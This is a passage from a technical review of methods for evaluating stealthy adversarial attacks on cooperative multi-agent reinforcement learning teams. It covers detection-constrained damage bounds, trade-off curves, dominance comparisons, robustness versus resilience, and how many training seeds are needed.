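$$\max_{\text{attacks}} \; D \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\bar z^{\,i}_t] \ge \theta^i \;\text{ for every observer } i \text{ and step } t,$$

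where $\bar z^{\,i}_t$ is the score that observer $i$ gives the victim at step $t$, and $\theta^i$ is that observer's threshold. (The paper minimises the team's return, which comes to the same thing because the clean return is fixed.)

This problem is too hard to solve directly. On the StarCraft map MMM, with nine observers and up to 150 steps, there are 1,350 limits, and most of them depend on several earlier actions. Kazari and colleagues therefore replace all the limits for one observer with a single limit on the discounted total of the per-step values $z$ that make up the score:

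$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} z^i_t\right] \ge \frac{\theta^i}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the total for an agent whose $z$ equals the threshold at every step.

Every attack that meets the original limits also meets the relaxed one. If the expected score never falls below the threshold, neither does the expected average of $z$ over the first $T$ steps, for any $T$, and the discounted total is a weighted sum of those averages. The relaxed limit also allows some attacks that the original limits exclude, because periods of normal behaviour can offset a short burst of abnormal behaviour. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of −0.7, three steps at $z = -2$ would trigger a detector with a three-step window, but they use only about 6 of the 70 points that the relaxed limit allows.

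The relaxed problem allows a larger set of attacks, so its maximum is an upper bound on the damage from any expectedly undetectable attack. If that maximum is 3 points, a defender knows that no such attack can do more than 3 points of damage to the team.

The bound can be loose for short episodes because the allowance of 70 points is calculated for an infinite sum. If the episode stops after 50 steps, the victim can average −1.77 per step and still meet the limit. For a task with a fixed length $H$, replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ gives a tighter limit, and the same argument works.

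An attack that is "undetectable in expectation" can still be detected often. Suppose that at some step the victim's score is 0 in half the episodes and −1.2 in the other half. The average of −0.6 is above a threshold of −0.7, yet the detector flags at least half the episodes. An attack can also violate the limit on the average and rarely be detected. If the score is −10 in one episode in ten and 0 in the rest, the average is −1, which is below the threshold, but the detector may flag only 10% of the episodes. The bound doesn't cover this second attack, so it doesn't limit the damage from every attack with a low detection rate.

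### The price of being noticed

The relaxed problem becomes easier if the attacker pays a price for suspicion instead of facing a limit. For a single observer, let $U$ be the victim's expected suspicion (the discounted total of $-z$) and $U_{\max}$ the limit on it. At a price of $\lambda$ per unit, the best the attacker can do is

$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\text{attacks}} \left[D - \lambda\,(U - U_{\max})\right].$$

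The coefficient $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. When $\lambda \ge 0$, the bracket is at least $D$ for any attack within the limit, so $d(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the constrained maximum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the bound is exact at the $\lambda$ that minimizes it. Their proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy strictly within the limit. The unattacked agent's policy should qualify if the threshold is sensible.

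Suppose an attacker can choose between attack A, which causes a return loss of 4 and a suspicion of 2, and attack B, which causes a return loss of 10 and a suspicion of 10. Doing nothing causes no return loss and no suspicion. The limit on suspicion is 6.

| Price $\lambda$ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of doing nothing | Upper bound $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
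| 0.75 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, and the attacker can reach it on average by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between A and B. The average suspicion is then exactly 6, but the suspicion is 10 in half the episodes, so this is another attack that is undetectable only in expectation.

The best penalty per unit of suspicion also shows how much more damage a looser limit would allow. Raising the limit on suspicion from 6 to 7 lets the attacker use B in five episodes out of eight, which increases the largest possible loss from 7 to 7.75. When the penalty is high, lowering the limit slightly prevents a lot of damage, but when it is close to zero, lowering the limit mostly adds false alarms.

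### Damage plotted against detection

Solving the problem at many detection limits gives a trade-off curve, which shows the largest possible damage at each level of detectability. An ROC curve can't replace it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that an ROC curve is computed from the same attacks at every threshold, while a capable attacker chooses a new attack for each one. If the attacker always stays just below the threshold, the detection rate is 0% by definition, however good the detector is.

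They propose plotting the most harm an undetected attack can do per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. They tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. A detector based on a simple linear model of the water's acidity had caught every attack in their first tests. When they adapted the attacks to the detector, the pH fell below 5 in less than three minutes, even with a more elaborate linear model. That is acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes and pipes. With the best of the nonlinear models they tried, the same drop would have taken more than five minutes.

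In the plant's water tank, a detector that judges each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with very frequent false alarms, while one that accumulates evidence could prevent it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

Kazari and colleagues drew similar curves for cooperative teams. They used the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM, the particle game Tag, and a foraging task in which five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid. For each task, they trained attacks on one victim at several prices and ran every attack for 400 episodes. They then plotted the detection rate, at a fixed false alarm rate, against a scaled reward:

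$$\text{scaled reward} = \frac{M - M_{\text{worst}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{worst}}}.$$

$M$ is the team's win rate in StarCraft and its return in the other two tasks, and $M_{\text{worst}}$ is the value of $M$ under an attack trained only for damage. A scaled reward of 1 means no harm, and 0 means as much harm as that attack causes. The scale does not show the absolute size of the damage. The StarCraft curves also do not measure return loss, since an attack can lower the return further after the win rate reaches zero.

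In both StarCraft maps and in Tag, stealthier attacks did less harm because the attacker had to keep the victim close to its normal policy to avoid detection. The exception was the foraging attack described earlier, which did full damage with a detection rate of only about 0.2. With 400 episodes, the sampling error on that rate is about ±4 percentage points, so the exception is unlikely to be due to chance.

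Kazari and colleagues suspect either that the agents' observations overlap too little or that the task needs very exact cooperation. An evaluator could test these explanations by giving the detector every agent's observations. If the detection rate rose sharply, the observers had lacked information, and sharing observations would help. If it stayed low, the harmful behaviour was close to normal, and the defender would do better to train a team that tolerates small errors.

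### Why a learned bound can be too low

$d(\lambda)$ is an upper bound only if the maximum covers all possible attacks. A learning algorithm searches for the best attack at each $\lambda$ but may not find it. In the example with attacks A and B, suppose the search at $\lambda = 0.75$ finds only an attack with a return loss of 5 and a suspicion of 4. This attack gives a value of 6.5, which is not an upper bound because a loss of 7 is possible. Like any tested attack, a learned one gives only a lower bound on the possible damage.

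The best penalty weight doesn't necessarily lead to the best attack either. At 0.75, A and B have the same value, so the algorithm may return A, which does too little damage, or B, which breaks the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a problem with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer places and otherwise as much as possible in the middle one. Choosing evenly between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weights on the three places single out this policy. If the weights are equal, all policies tie, including one that never leaves an outer place.

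The 2019 paper concluded that the usual method, which adjusts the penalty weight after each round of training, converges to the optimal solution under mild assumptions, and Kazari and colleagues relied on that result. The 2021 paper, by the same four researchers as the 2019 one, shows that the method doesn't generally converge to an optimal policy. It guarantees only that behaviour averaged over all the adjustments meets the limits and comes close to the best value.

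*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) calls part of this shortfall the "response gap". It studies teams with hidden hostile members and evaluates a team policy by how far its worst-case return falls below the best worst-case return any policy could have. It splits this difference into the gap under the attack that actually occurred and the response gap, which measures how far that attack was from the worst case. A test against a weak attack reveals only the first gap. For example, if the best possible worst-case return is 12, and a team scores 10 under the observed attack but would score 8 under the worst one, each gap is 2 points.

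### Comparing attacks by dominance

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require weighting the measures, and it can also show that a learned trade-off curve falls short of the true one.

In their 2025 work on agents with continuous actions, Kazari and colleagues published the team reward and the detector's AUC for five attacks on one victim, with 500 episodes per attack. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In World Comm, a team of four chases an opponent that can hide in forests, and in Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball across the screen. The table gives the return loss, worked out from the published rewards, with the AUC in brackets:

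| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for damage | 94.9 (0.996) | 36.9 (0.993) | 10.9 (0.995) | 145.5 (0.999) |
| Stealthy, lower price | 84.2 (0.929) | 36.7 (0.988) | 9.8 (0.992) | 133.1 (0.907) |
| Stealthy, higher price | 76.9 (0.954) | 32.6 (0.968) | 7.5 (0.912) | 89.3 (0.876) |
| Random actions | 62.9 (0.995) | 33.7 (0.843) | 7.2 (0.677) | 26.5 (0.997) |
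| Small shifts in the victim's actions | 30.0 (0.674) | 11.4 (0.653) | 2.9 (0.884) | 13.5 (0.581) |

In Pistonball, a higher detection penalty lowered both the AUC and the damage, as expected. In Multiwalker, doubling the penalty produced an attack that did less damage and was easier to detect, so the attack trained with the lower penalty dominates it. In Tag, even random actions dominate the attack trained with the higher penalty. Training penalised unusual normality scores rather than the AUC itself, which may partly explain the Multiwalker and Tag results, but the search probably also missed better attacks.

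In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's clean return by 19%, two thirds as much damage as the worst attack did, and Kazari and colleagues' detector had an AUC of only 0.677 against them. Kazari and colleagues describe this damage as negligible and conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape their detector. That conclusion fits Pistonball much better, where the least detectable attack reduced the return by 6%.

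Niu and colleagues compare their collective, disguised and spied attacks with five older ones: AMI, IMAP and attacks by research groups led by Gleave, Wu and Guo. They adapted the older attacks to several hostile agents that don't share observations. For damage they report the adversary's reward, averaged over five random seeds. This isn't the team's return loss, and without clean returns for the team a reader can't calculate $D$. For stealth they report exposure intensity, the number of alarms per step. These are the results for four hostile agents on the map 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z:

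| Attack | Adversary reward (higher is stronger) | Exposure intensity (lower is stealthier) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | 19.41 | 2.17 |
| Disguised | 18.93 | 1.92 |
| Spied | 18.57 | 1.45 |
| IMAP | 18.24 | 2.03 |
| Gleave | 18.17 | 2.20 |
| Wu | 17.81 | 2.21 |
| Guo | 17.79 | 1.90 |
| AMI | 17.64 | 2.45 |

The spied attack dominates all five older attacks. The disguised attack dominates all of them except Guo's, which is marginally stealthier, and the collective attack dominates three of them. None of the three new attacks dominates another, so the choice between them depends on how much stealth matters.

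In two of the twelve combinations of map and group size, at least one older attack dominates a new one. With four hostile agents on MMM, IMAP and Gleave's attack both dominate the spied attack. IMAP, for example, had a higher reward (18.80 against 18.62) and a lower exposure intensity (1.72 against 2.07). With three hostile agents on the same map, Guo's attack dominates the disguised attack.

Dominance also depends on how an evaluator measures stealth. On MMM with two hostile agents, the result changes if stealth is measured by the rough number of alarms per battle instead of alarms per step. The collective attack then dominates the other two new attacks, with the highest reward and the fewest alarms.

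### An attack that no weighting selects

On 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z with four hostile agents, the disguised attack does not rank first under any weighted sum of reward and exposure. If the score is the reward minus $r$ times the exposure intensity, the collective attack beats the disguised one whenever $r$ is below 1.92, and the spied attack beats it whenever $r$ is above 0.77. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two attacks scores higher than the disguised one at every $r$.

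On a graph of reward against exposure, the disguised attack lies below the straight line that joins the other two. At its exposure of 1.92, the height of the line is

$$18.57 + \frac{1.92 - 1.45}{2.17 - 1.45}\,(19.41 - 18.57) = 19.12,$$

which is 0.19 more than the disguised attack's reward of 18.93. A limit on exposure can still select it. With a limit of 2.0, the disguised attack has the highest reward of the eight.

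The gap of 0.19 is small, only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the disguised attack's reward across seeds (0.17), and Niu and colleagues give no spread for exposure. The evidence for such a gap is better on MMM with two hostile agents, where the disguised attack falls 0.27 below the line and none of the three rewards has a standard deviation above 0.09. Across all 12 combinations, the disguised attack is below the line in five and above it in seven.

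Each point also represents only one setting of an attack. The disguised and spied attacks have a trigger level that determines when the agents misbehave, and raising it lowers both reward and exposure. A fair comparison would use the whole curve for each attack, since another setting might produce a point above the line.

Weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs when an evaluator compares a short list of fixed attacks, as published papers do. But an attacker could do better than the disguised attack by using the collective attack in 65% of battles and the spied attack in the rest, for an average reward of 19.12 at an exposure of 1.92. Paternain and colleagues proved more generally that setting limits and using weighted sums give the same set of best trade-offs over all randomised policies, as long as each measure is an expected discounted total.

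Mixing helps the attacker less if the limit applies to each battle separately. The mixed attacker's exposure still averages 2.17 in the battles where it uses the collective attack, and an operator who reviews battles one by one would see that. A defender who cares about single episodes should therefore consider all undominated attacks, including those below the line.

### Loss before the attacked agent is removed

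Under a detection limit, an attack counts as over once it raises an alarm, but the team also loses reward before then. Kazari and colleagues suggest that operators could use alarms to remove or replace misbehaving agents. Evaluations could therefore also measure the return lost before removal, which expresses damage and detection speed in the same unit.

Suppose an attack costs the team $\ell$ points per step in an episode of $H$ steps. The detector catches it in a share $q$ of episodes, after $\tau$ steps on average, and a normal replacement takes over at once. The expected loss before removal is

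$$L = \ell\,[\,q\tau + (1-q)H\,].$$

Two invented attacks on a 60-step task show how this can change a ranking:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per step | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Return loss with no detector | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Episodes in which the detector catches it | 95% | 40% |
| Average steps to the alarm, when caught | 5 | 20 |
| Expected loss before removal | 1.55 | 3.52 |

Without a detector, X does two and a half times as much damage as Y. With removal, it does less than half as much.

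Missed episodes make up only 5% of the episodes under attack X but account for 0.6 of the 1.55 points lost. In their 2025 tests, Kazari and colleagues found that the detector caught all the high-impact attacks in fewer than five steps on average, but they averaged only over episodes with an alarm. Using only such an average would put the loss from X at 1.0 instead of 1.55. Their 2023 definition, which counts a missed episode up to its end, is the right one for this calculation.

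If no replacement is available, the team must also play on without the agent. Suppose it loses 0.05 points per remaining step as a result. The total then rises to 4.16 points for X and 4.32 for Y. These are almost equal because the early removal that stops X also leaves the team short-handed for longer.

False alarms also reduce the team's return. If the detector wrongly removes an agent in 5% of clean episodes, halfway through on average, the team loses an expected 0.075 points per clean episode. Removal saves 7.84 points in each episode attacked by X, so the team would do better to ignore the alarm unless X attacks more than about one episode in 105.

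The formula assumes that damage builds up evenly and stops when the agent is removed. In a StarCraft battle, an agent's early mistake may lose the fight long after the agent is removed. An evaluator with a simulator can avoid the assumption by switching on the removal rule, rerunning the attacked episodes and subtracting the new average return from the clean one.

### What the evaluator has to decide

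All these methods depend on the chosen detector and measures, but they differ in what else the evaluator must settle:

| Method | Further decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on detection | the limit, and whether it applies on average or to every episode | the largest loss found within the limit |
| Trade-off curve | the range of limits to cover | a curve, with the choice left to the reader |
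| Weighted sum | the weights, and the units or ranges of each measure | one score per attack |
| Loss before removal | the removal rule, and what happens to the team afterwards | one loss, in points of return |

An idle attacker can get the highest weighted score by being perfectly stealthy, but under a detection limit it loses to any permitted attack that does some damage, because its own return loss is zero. However, a tiny change in the limit can change which attack ranks first. On 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, raising the exposure limit from 1.91 to 1.92 changes the strongest of Niu and colleagues' attacks from the spied one to the disguised one. A limit is therefore most convincing when it is set by something outside the experiment, such as the number of false alarms that operators can handle in a day.

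A curve avoids this sensitivity, but it requires many more attacks and doesn't always show which of two attack methods or detectors is better, because their curves can cross. It also shows only two measures. To include attack cost, an evaluator can draw a separate curve for each budget or report the measures side by side. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) reports them side by side for a defender that disguises its movements to mislead an observer. For each tolerated detection probability, it finds the strongest deception that meets the limit with 95% confidence, then reports the detection probability, the amount of deception and the cost to the defender's main task separately.

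## How far a score carries over to other teams, perturbations and runs

A return loss measures the effect of one attack on one trained team, but readers often generalize from it. They may assume that other teams trained the same way would lose about as much, or that a team that copes with false observations would also cope with a hostile teammate. Li and colleagues tested such assumptions in 2025 with 82,620 experiments, using about 230,000 GPU hours.

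One study used 18 tasks: six with simulated robot hands, six with groups of drones, three in traffic control and three in keeping a power grid's voltage stable. It trained the teams with three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO) and changed one training setting at a time, which gave 34 configurations with five seeds each. It then froze the teams and measured their returns in 27 conditions: one without interference, 13 during a perturbation and 13 after it. This gave 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 measurements.

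Six of the 13 perturbations falsify observations and six corrupt actions. In each group, the interference is random, chosen step by step to do harm, or learned, and it affects one agent or all of them. The remaining perturbation changes features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles.

### One perturbation is a poor guide to another

Li and colleagues calculated how strongly the returns under each pair of perturbations correlate. The correlations were lower between perturbations of different types (observation, action or environment) than between perturbations of the same type. They were also lower between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents than between attacks with the same number of victims.

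The evidence for a difference between types of perturbation is stronger than the evidence for a difference between attacking one agent and attacking all agents. The published degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations for the comparison of types, but 13 perturbations form only 78 pairs, so the researchers seem to have entered each pair twice. The comparison by number of victims appears to have the same problem. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics, and only the difference between types would still be significant. The attacks on one agent were also at least twice as strong as those on all agents, so the comparison by number of victims varied attack strength as well.

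Another weakness is that the environment test varies some settings, such as the weight of the rotation reward in the robot-hand tasks, that would change the return even if the team behaved exactly as before.

An earlier and much smaller experiment shows what a single test can miss. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two algorithms on two StarCraft maps in three ways. (This is not the Guo whose attack Niu and colleagues used for comparison.) The state test falsifies observations, and the action test turns one agent into a traitor. The reward test reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training, so it produces a new team. These are the return losses, worked out from the published returns:

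| Map and algorithm | Clean return | State test | Action test | Reward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 19.74 | 7.89 | 9.67 | 14.42 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 20.00 | 2.09 | 8.41 | 20.00 |
| 11m, QMIX | 20.00 | 10.24 | 10.12 | 20.00 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 20.00 | 5.38 | 9.47 | 14.11 |

On 2s3z, MAPPO still won 66% of its battles in the state test, which looks fairly robust, but it won none in the other two tests. After training on the altered rewards, its agents did no damage to the enemy. Replays of the reward test showed agents fleeing, probably because the reversed rewards were mostly those for hurting the enemy.

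Each figure comes from 32 battles, and Guo and colleagues give no measure of spread. The 66% win rate is 21 wins, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 80%. The whole interval is far above zero, so the results of the tests do differ for this team. The table is much weaker evidence about how the algorithms compare, because MAPPO lost more than QMIX in the reward test on 2s3z but less on 11m, and another training run might reverse either result.

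Defences can also fail to carry over to other attacks. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that older robust training methods did well against the attacks they were designed for, but that their win rates dropped sharply under the paper's own attack.

Even a proven guarantee covers only the changes it names. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, train teams for the worst environment in a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. They prove that

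$$Q^{\mathcal{P}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \le Q^{P}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every environment } P \in \mathcal{P},$$

where $Q$ is the best expected return after history $\mathbf{h}$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The worst-case value on the left is therefore a safe lower estimate, but only if the real environment belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. A traitor in the team is a different kind of change, and the guarantee says nothing about it unless the set includes its effects.

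### Clean performance and training settings

Under mild perturbations, the teams with the highest clean returns tended to have the highest perturbed returns. This link weakened as perturbations did more damage. Across perturbations, its strength was closely related to the amount of damage, with a correlation of 0.85 for returns during the perturbation and 0.76 for returns after it.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If an attack leaves every team with almost the same low return, there is little variation left for clean performance to predict. Whatever the cause, a high clean return is weak evidence that a team will withstand a strong attack.

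The pattern was weak for action perturbations (a correlation of 0.37), but the correlation rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues left out MADDPG. MADDPG teams coped better with corrupted actions, perhaps because this algorithm adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with false observations. Which algorithm is more robust therefore depends on whether actions or observations are perturbed, even with the same tasks and training budget.

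Li and colleagues found that training settings (hyperparameters) affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. The size of this effect depends on the range of settings, and they varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 while comparing only three algorithms, all based on policy gradients. Still, a score from attacking one MAPPO team reflects that team's settings, and another team trained with MAPPO might lose much more or much less return.

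Gorsane and colleagues found a similar problem in results without attacks. Published win rates for QMIX on the StarCraft map MMM2 differed between papers, even when the game version, training time and reported details were the same. Two papers that attack QMIX teams on this map may therefore have started with quite different victim teams.

The settings also matter when comparing defences, because a new defence could easily appear to beat a baseline that was just badly tuned. By choosing the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues raised the clean return by an average of 53%, the return under perturbation by 35% and the return after it by 60%. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings on the same tests they used to report the gains. But settings chosen for ordinary teams also raised the return under perturbation by 66% for teams trained with ERNIE,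 a robust training method.

A score can depend on when training stopped. Robustness kept changing after the clean return had levelled off, so two saved versions of one team can have equal clean returns but lose different amounts of return when perturbed. Li and colleagues recommend saving the version with the best combined score for clean, perturbed and recovered performance. An evaluator who does this should run the final test with attacks that were not used to choose the version.

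### Robustness and resilience

Return loss also leaves out what happens when the interference stops, which Li and colleagues measure separately as resilience. Their formulas for robustness and resilience are:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

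Here $u$ is a perturbation drawn from the test set, $s_0$ is a normal starting state, and $s_u$ is the state at time $t_u$, when the perturbation ends. The perturbation acts throughout the robustness test but not during the resilience test.

Take an invented team of delivery robots that earns 1 point per step in episodes of 20 steps. Attack X makes the robots stop half the time. Attack Y sends them to wrong addresses, which also halves their deliveries but leaves them scattered across the city. When the attack ends, the robots begin another episode from wherever they are:

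| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 20 | 20 |
| Return during the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Return loss $D$ | 10 | 10 |
| Return in the next episode | 20 | 12 |
| Total loss over both episodes | 10 | 18 |

The two attacks have the same $D$, but Y lowers the team's total return by almost twice as much because the robots need eight steps to get back into position.

Li and colleagues illustrate the distinction with pairs of drones. In one task, each drone had to reach its own goal. Under continuous observation noise, the drones got close but drifted around their goals, and once the noise stopped they reached them precisely. That team was resilient but not robust. In another task, the drones shared a goal among obstacles. They still reached it when the obstacles became larger and more numerous, apart from minor collisions, but failed when they started from the disturbed state.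 (The paper's appendix has the headings of these two cases the wrong way round.)

In the second drone task, the drones failed to recover because the disturbed state was closer to the goal than the normal start, and they accelerated too fast, overshot and couldn't settle. This position was easier than usual but unfamiliar to them, so a low resilience score may reflect a gap in training more than lasting damage from the attack.

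If an attack ends when most of the work is done, even a team that recovers perfectly earns little, because little reward is still available. A fair comparison would start a second run from the state an unattacked team reaches at the same moment. In StarCraft, where dead units don't come back, resilience also depends heavily on when the attack stops, so the evaluator should report $t_u$.

### If the team could adapt

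Most attack experiments keep the team's policies fixed. *Model and Method*, a paper on training-time attacks, argues that this may exaggerate the harm, because the team has had no chance to learn to expect the attacker. Its own attacks interfere with the agents' choice of actions during training, so the agents can learn from the disturbed experience.

The objection applies to learning from one episode to the next, which $D$ leaves out. A frozen policy can still respond to events within an episode, and $D$ includes the effect of that response. Zhu and colleagues built an attack that tries to predict how unattacked teammates will compensate. As the damage grew, the actions changed more from one step to the next, which they interpret as stronger compensation.

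Whether this makes $D$ too high depends on how people use the team. If operators deploy fixed policies, as is usual after centralised training, $D$ is the right measure of the harm until somebody retrains them. If the agents keep learning, they may adapt to the attack, but the attack may also corrupt what they learn. In the reward test by Guo and colleagues, the MAPPO team on 2s3z learned from corrupted rewards and finished with a return of 0, compared with 11.59 for the frozen team with a traitor.

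An evaluator can measure adaptation by training the team under attack for a fixed number of episodes and reporting the return loss before and after. The attacker should then get the same chance to retrain. Otherwise the loss after training would understate the harm, because the adapted team would be facing an attack designed for its old policy.

### Maps that a team can win blind

A small loss may say more about the task than about the team. The blind StarCraft teams that Ellis and colleagues trained, whose agents received only their identity and the time step, did much better on some maps than on others:

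| Maps | Blind teams compared with normal teams |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | no visible difference with MAPPO |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | clearly worse, but still with high win rates |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | no good policy learned |

Many of the attack results in earlier sections come from maps in the top row. Lin and colleagues used 2s3z, Zhou and Liu used 3s5z, and the AdapAM study used 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane.

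Large losses on these maps reflect how the particular teams had learned to use their observations. Small losses are harder to interpret, because a defence tested only on 1c3s5z could score perfectly against observation attacks by training the team to follow a fixed routine. That routine might fail if the units started somewhere else.

A team trained without observations is a useful control. If it does as well as the normal team on a map, results on that map can't distinguish a defence that helps agents handle false observations from one that only teaches them to ignore all observations. The normal team does better on all SMACv2 maps.

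The problem also occurs outside StarCraft. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) shows that agents trained together can settle on conventions that depend on neither their observations nor their memory. Such a team may lose little return under sensor noise but most of it when one member stops following the convention, so robustness to observation attacks may not carry over to action attacks.

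Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including the StarCraft-style SMAX. Agents with memory did reliably better than agents without it in only 16 of them. They also measured how much an agent's observation $O$ reveals about its action $A$:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{I(O;A)}{H(A)}.$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action, and $I(O;A)$ is the part of it that knowing the observation removes. The ratio $I(O;A)/H(A)$ is 0 if the action is independent of the observation and 1 if the observation determines the action.

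When Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations in two particle tasks, the return fell more in Spread, where relevance was higher, than in Reference. This fits the idea that teams that use their observations less are less sensitive to noise, but two tasks are too few to establish a rule. Relevance also can't replace the blind control. On a map where every battle unfolds the same way, the observation shows how far the battle has progressed, so it would predict the actions even of a team following a memorised script.

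The results also suggest that the redesign of the StarCraft benchmark may not have solved everything. One agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's action in six of nine older-style SMAX maps and two of three newer-style ones. The share is two-thirds in both groups, although three maps are too few for a firm comparison.

### What repeated runs add

Some published differences between attacks are too small to support a ranking. On the map MMM with four hostile agents, Niu and colleagues report an adversary reward of 19.16 ± 0.01 for their collective attack and 19.14 ± 0.02 for AMI, where ± gives the standard deviation over five seeds. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.02 has a 95% interval of about −0.005 to 0.045, so either attack could be stronger. Even if the difference is real, it is only 0.1% of the reward.

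The same row of results includes an attack with a reward of 17.58 ± 2.16. The 95% interval for its average is 14.9 to 20.3, which includes the averages of all seven other attacks. One bad run could explain the wide spread, since four runs at 18.55 and one at 13.72 would give these figures. An attacker would discard the bad run. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), which introduced the IMAP attack, points out that attackers can train with several seeds and use the best result. Papers should therefore publish every run, or at least the best one alongside the average.

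What a measure of spread covers depends on what the evaluator repeated:

| Repeated with new seeds | Variation covered | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | luck during play | one team under one trained attack |
| Attack training | luck in finding a strong attack | one team under an attack method |
| Team training | differences between teams trained the same way | a training method under an attack method |

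Niu and colleagues trained one team per map, froze it and used it for all their experiments, so their five seeds give no evidence of how a second team would fare.

Suppose an evaluator trains $V$ teams, trains $A$ attacks against each, and estimates every loss from $n$ matched pairs of episodes. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{VA} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{VAn},$$

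where $\sigma_V$, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations between teams, between attacks on the same team and between episodes. Let these be 2, 1 and 4 points, with 100 pairs of episodes per attack. Five attacks on one team give a standard error of 2.06 points, while one attack on each of five teams gives 1.02. The number of attacks and episodes is the same, but only extra teams reduce the largest term. For a claim about one particular team, that term drops out, and it makes more sense to spend the effort on more attacks.

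*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trained eight agents, picked the one with the median result, and carried out about seventy training runs to find the strongest attacker against it. This tested one agent's weaknesses thoroughly but doesn't show whether the other seven share them. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested each agent against 2,328 attackers of three types, because the strength of a learned attack depends on its training settings.

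Worst-case results can vary much more between trained teams than averages do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), three teams trained with different seeds had average success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Their success rates in the worst attack condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, a range of 11.7 percentage points compared with 0.5 for the averages. Testing only the third team would have made the worst case look much milder.

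There is no agreed number of training runs. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten, and found that a third of the 75 papers they reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites arguments for at least 20 runs, and for 50 or more in complex environments. It also found that 44 of 66 studies paid too little attention to variation between trained policies.

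*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how much extra seeds narrow the 95% interval. Averaged over its tasks, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With very few seeds, the runs can also agree by chance, which makes the interval misleadingly narrow. These figures are for training without attacks, and the worst-case results above suggest that returns under attack may need more seeds.

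The usual confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviation, works poorly when a few runs fail badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the bootstrap for such skewed results. The bootstrap draws many new samples of the same size from the observed runs, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. It can't account for failures missing from the observed runs, so it doesn't replace doing more runs.

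The book also warns about making many comparisons. Comparing one new attack with five older ones on twelve combinations of map and group size takes 60 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if all the attacks were equally strong.

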